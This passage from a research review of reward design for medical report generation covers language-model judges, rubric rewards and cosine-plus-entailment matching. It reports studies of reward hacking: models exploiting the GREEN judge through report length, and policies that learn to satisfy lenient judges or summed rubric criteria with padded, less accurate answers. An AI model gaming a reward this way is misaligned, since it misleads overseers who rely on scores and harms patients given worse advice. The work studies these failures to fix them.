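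Gundersen and colleagues warn that models can exploit GREEN, a judge that uses a language model to count errors, by changing the length of their reports. Language-model judges are also slower than encoders, which lengthened training in Tziakouri and Menolascina's experiment.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judge's task into specific criteria, each with a weight, and the reward is usually the weighted share of them that the answer meets. Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reduces this work by reusing general criteria across cases. *FaithMed* (2026) uses rubrics designed by clinicians to reward individual reasoning steps,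 which worked better than one reward for the whole process.

The judge may still misapply a clear criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical questions. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly marked 4.8% of criteria as met, GPT-4o-mini 10.3%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B 37.1%. HiMed-RL also uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as its judge, but for a different task.

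Training made these errors more common when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that, according to the training judge, the model had started to meet. The share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. For about a fifth of all the wrongly credited criteria, the answer covered the right topic without making the required claim, which is also a typical failure of cosine similarity.

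Using a better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding something undesirable.

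Adding up the criteria can also give a draft that misses the main finding a higher score than one that reports it. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for reporting a pneumothorax, giving its size, and commenting on the heart, the bones and the diaphragm. A draft that wrongly rules out the pneumothorax but covers the other structures gets 3/5, while a draft that reports only the small pneumothorax gets 2/5.

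*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found this effect in medical consultations. It measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each case, and appropriateness with separate criteria from physicians, which were not used in training. A language model applied both sets. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
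| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria in groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed criteria replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in the text. Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

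In the grouped version, an answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping alone, without rewording the criteria or adding failure conditions, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but even the full grouped version remained well below the untrained model. The paper doesn't report the judge's cost, but the judge had to score 153,600 answers during training (300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question).

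### Using cosine to find the pair

These results suggest using cosine similarity to find which sentences to compare, rather than as the reward itself. It places "no pneumothorax" close to "small pneumothorax", which is a weakness in a reward but helps match sentences about the same finding. An encoder can pair the two phrases, and an entailment model can then reject the match. The cosine doesn't enter the reward, so the model being trained can't earn credit for a contradiction just by using similar words.

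Checking each sentence only against its closest match also saves computation. For a ten-sentence draft and a ten-sentence reference, checking every pair in both directions takes 200 entailment judgements, while checking only the closest matches takes 20. The encoder has to process each sentence only once.

Miura and colleagues built a reward like this in 2020. For each sentence that mentions a medical entity, BERTScore finds the most similar sentence in the other report, and an entailment model then labels the pair. An entity that appears in both reports counts as a match unless the label is "contradiction". In the pleural effusion example, the entailment model labels the pair a contradiction, so the shared words no longer raise the reward.

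The first stage can still pick the wrong sentence. If it pairs "no pneumothorax" with "no pleural effusion", the entailment model will probably label the pair neutral, and "pneumothorax" will count as a match because the word appears elsewhere in the reference. Passing the three or four closest sentences to the entailment model would reduce this risk. A stricter rule would require the reference to support the finding, not just avoid contradicting it, but would reject more correct paraphrases.

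Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. Miura and colleagues' system scored up to 22.1 points higher than earlier systems on F1 for extracted clinical findings, and human evaluators found its reports more complete and consistent. But the system also included a new report-writing model and other rewards, so the second stage may have contributed only a small part of the gain.

MedAgent-R1, a more recent paper with a related design, uses embeddings to find passages and the entailment model to check each claim. It also rewards searches whose results have a cosine above 0.5 with the query. Removing this cosine reward lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and raised unsupported claims from 4.7% to 6.5%, while removing every reward for support raised them to 28.5%. The cosine reward helped with the search, but most of the reduction in unsupported claims came from the entailment model.

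Sahoo and colleagues' search for contradictory papers also did far better with a contradiction detector than with embeddings alone, although keyword search supplied the candidates. None of these studies trained the same report-writing model with cosine alone, with an entailment check alone and with both. If radiologists counted the errors in each case, that comparison would show how much the entailment check adds and how often the cosine stage prevents that check from catching a mistake.
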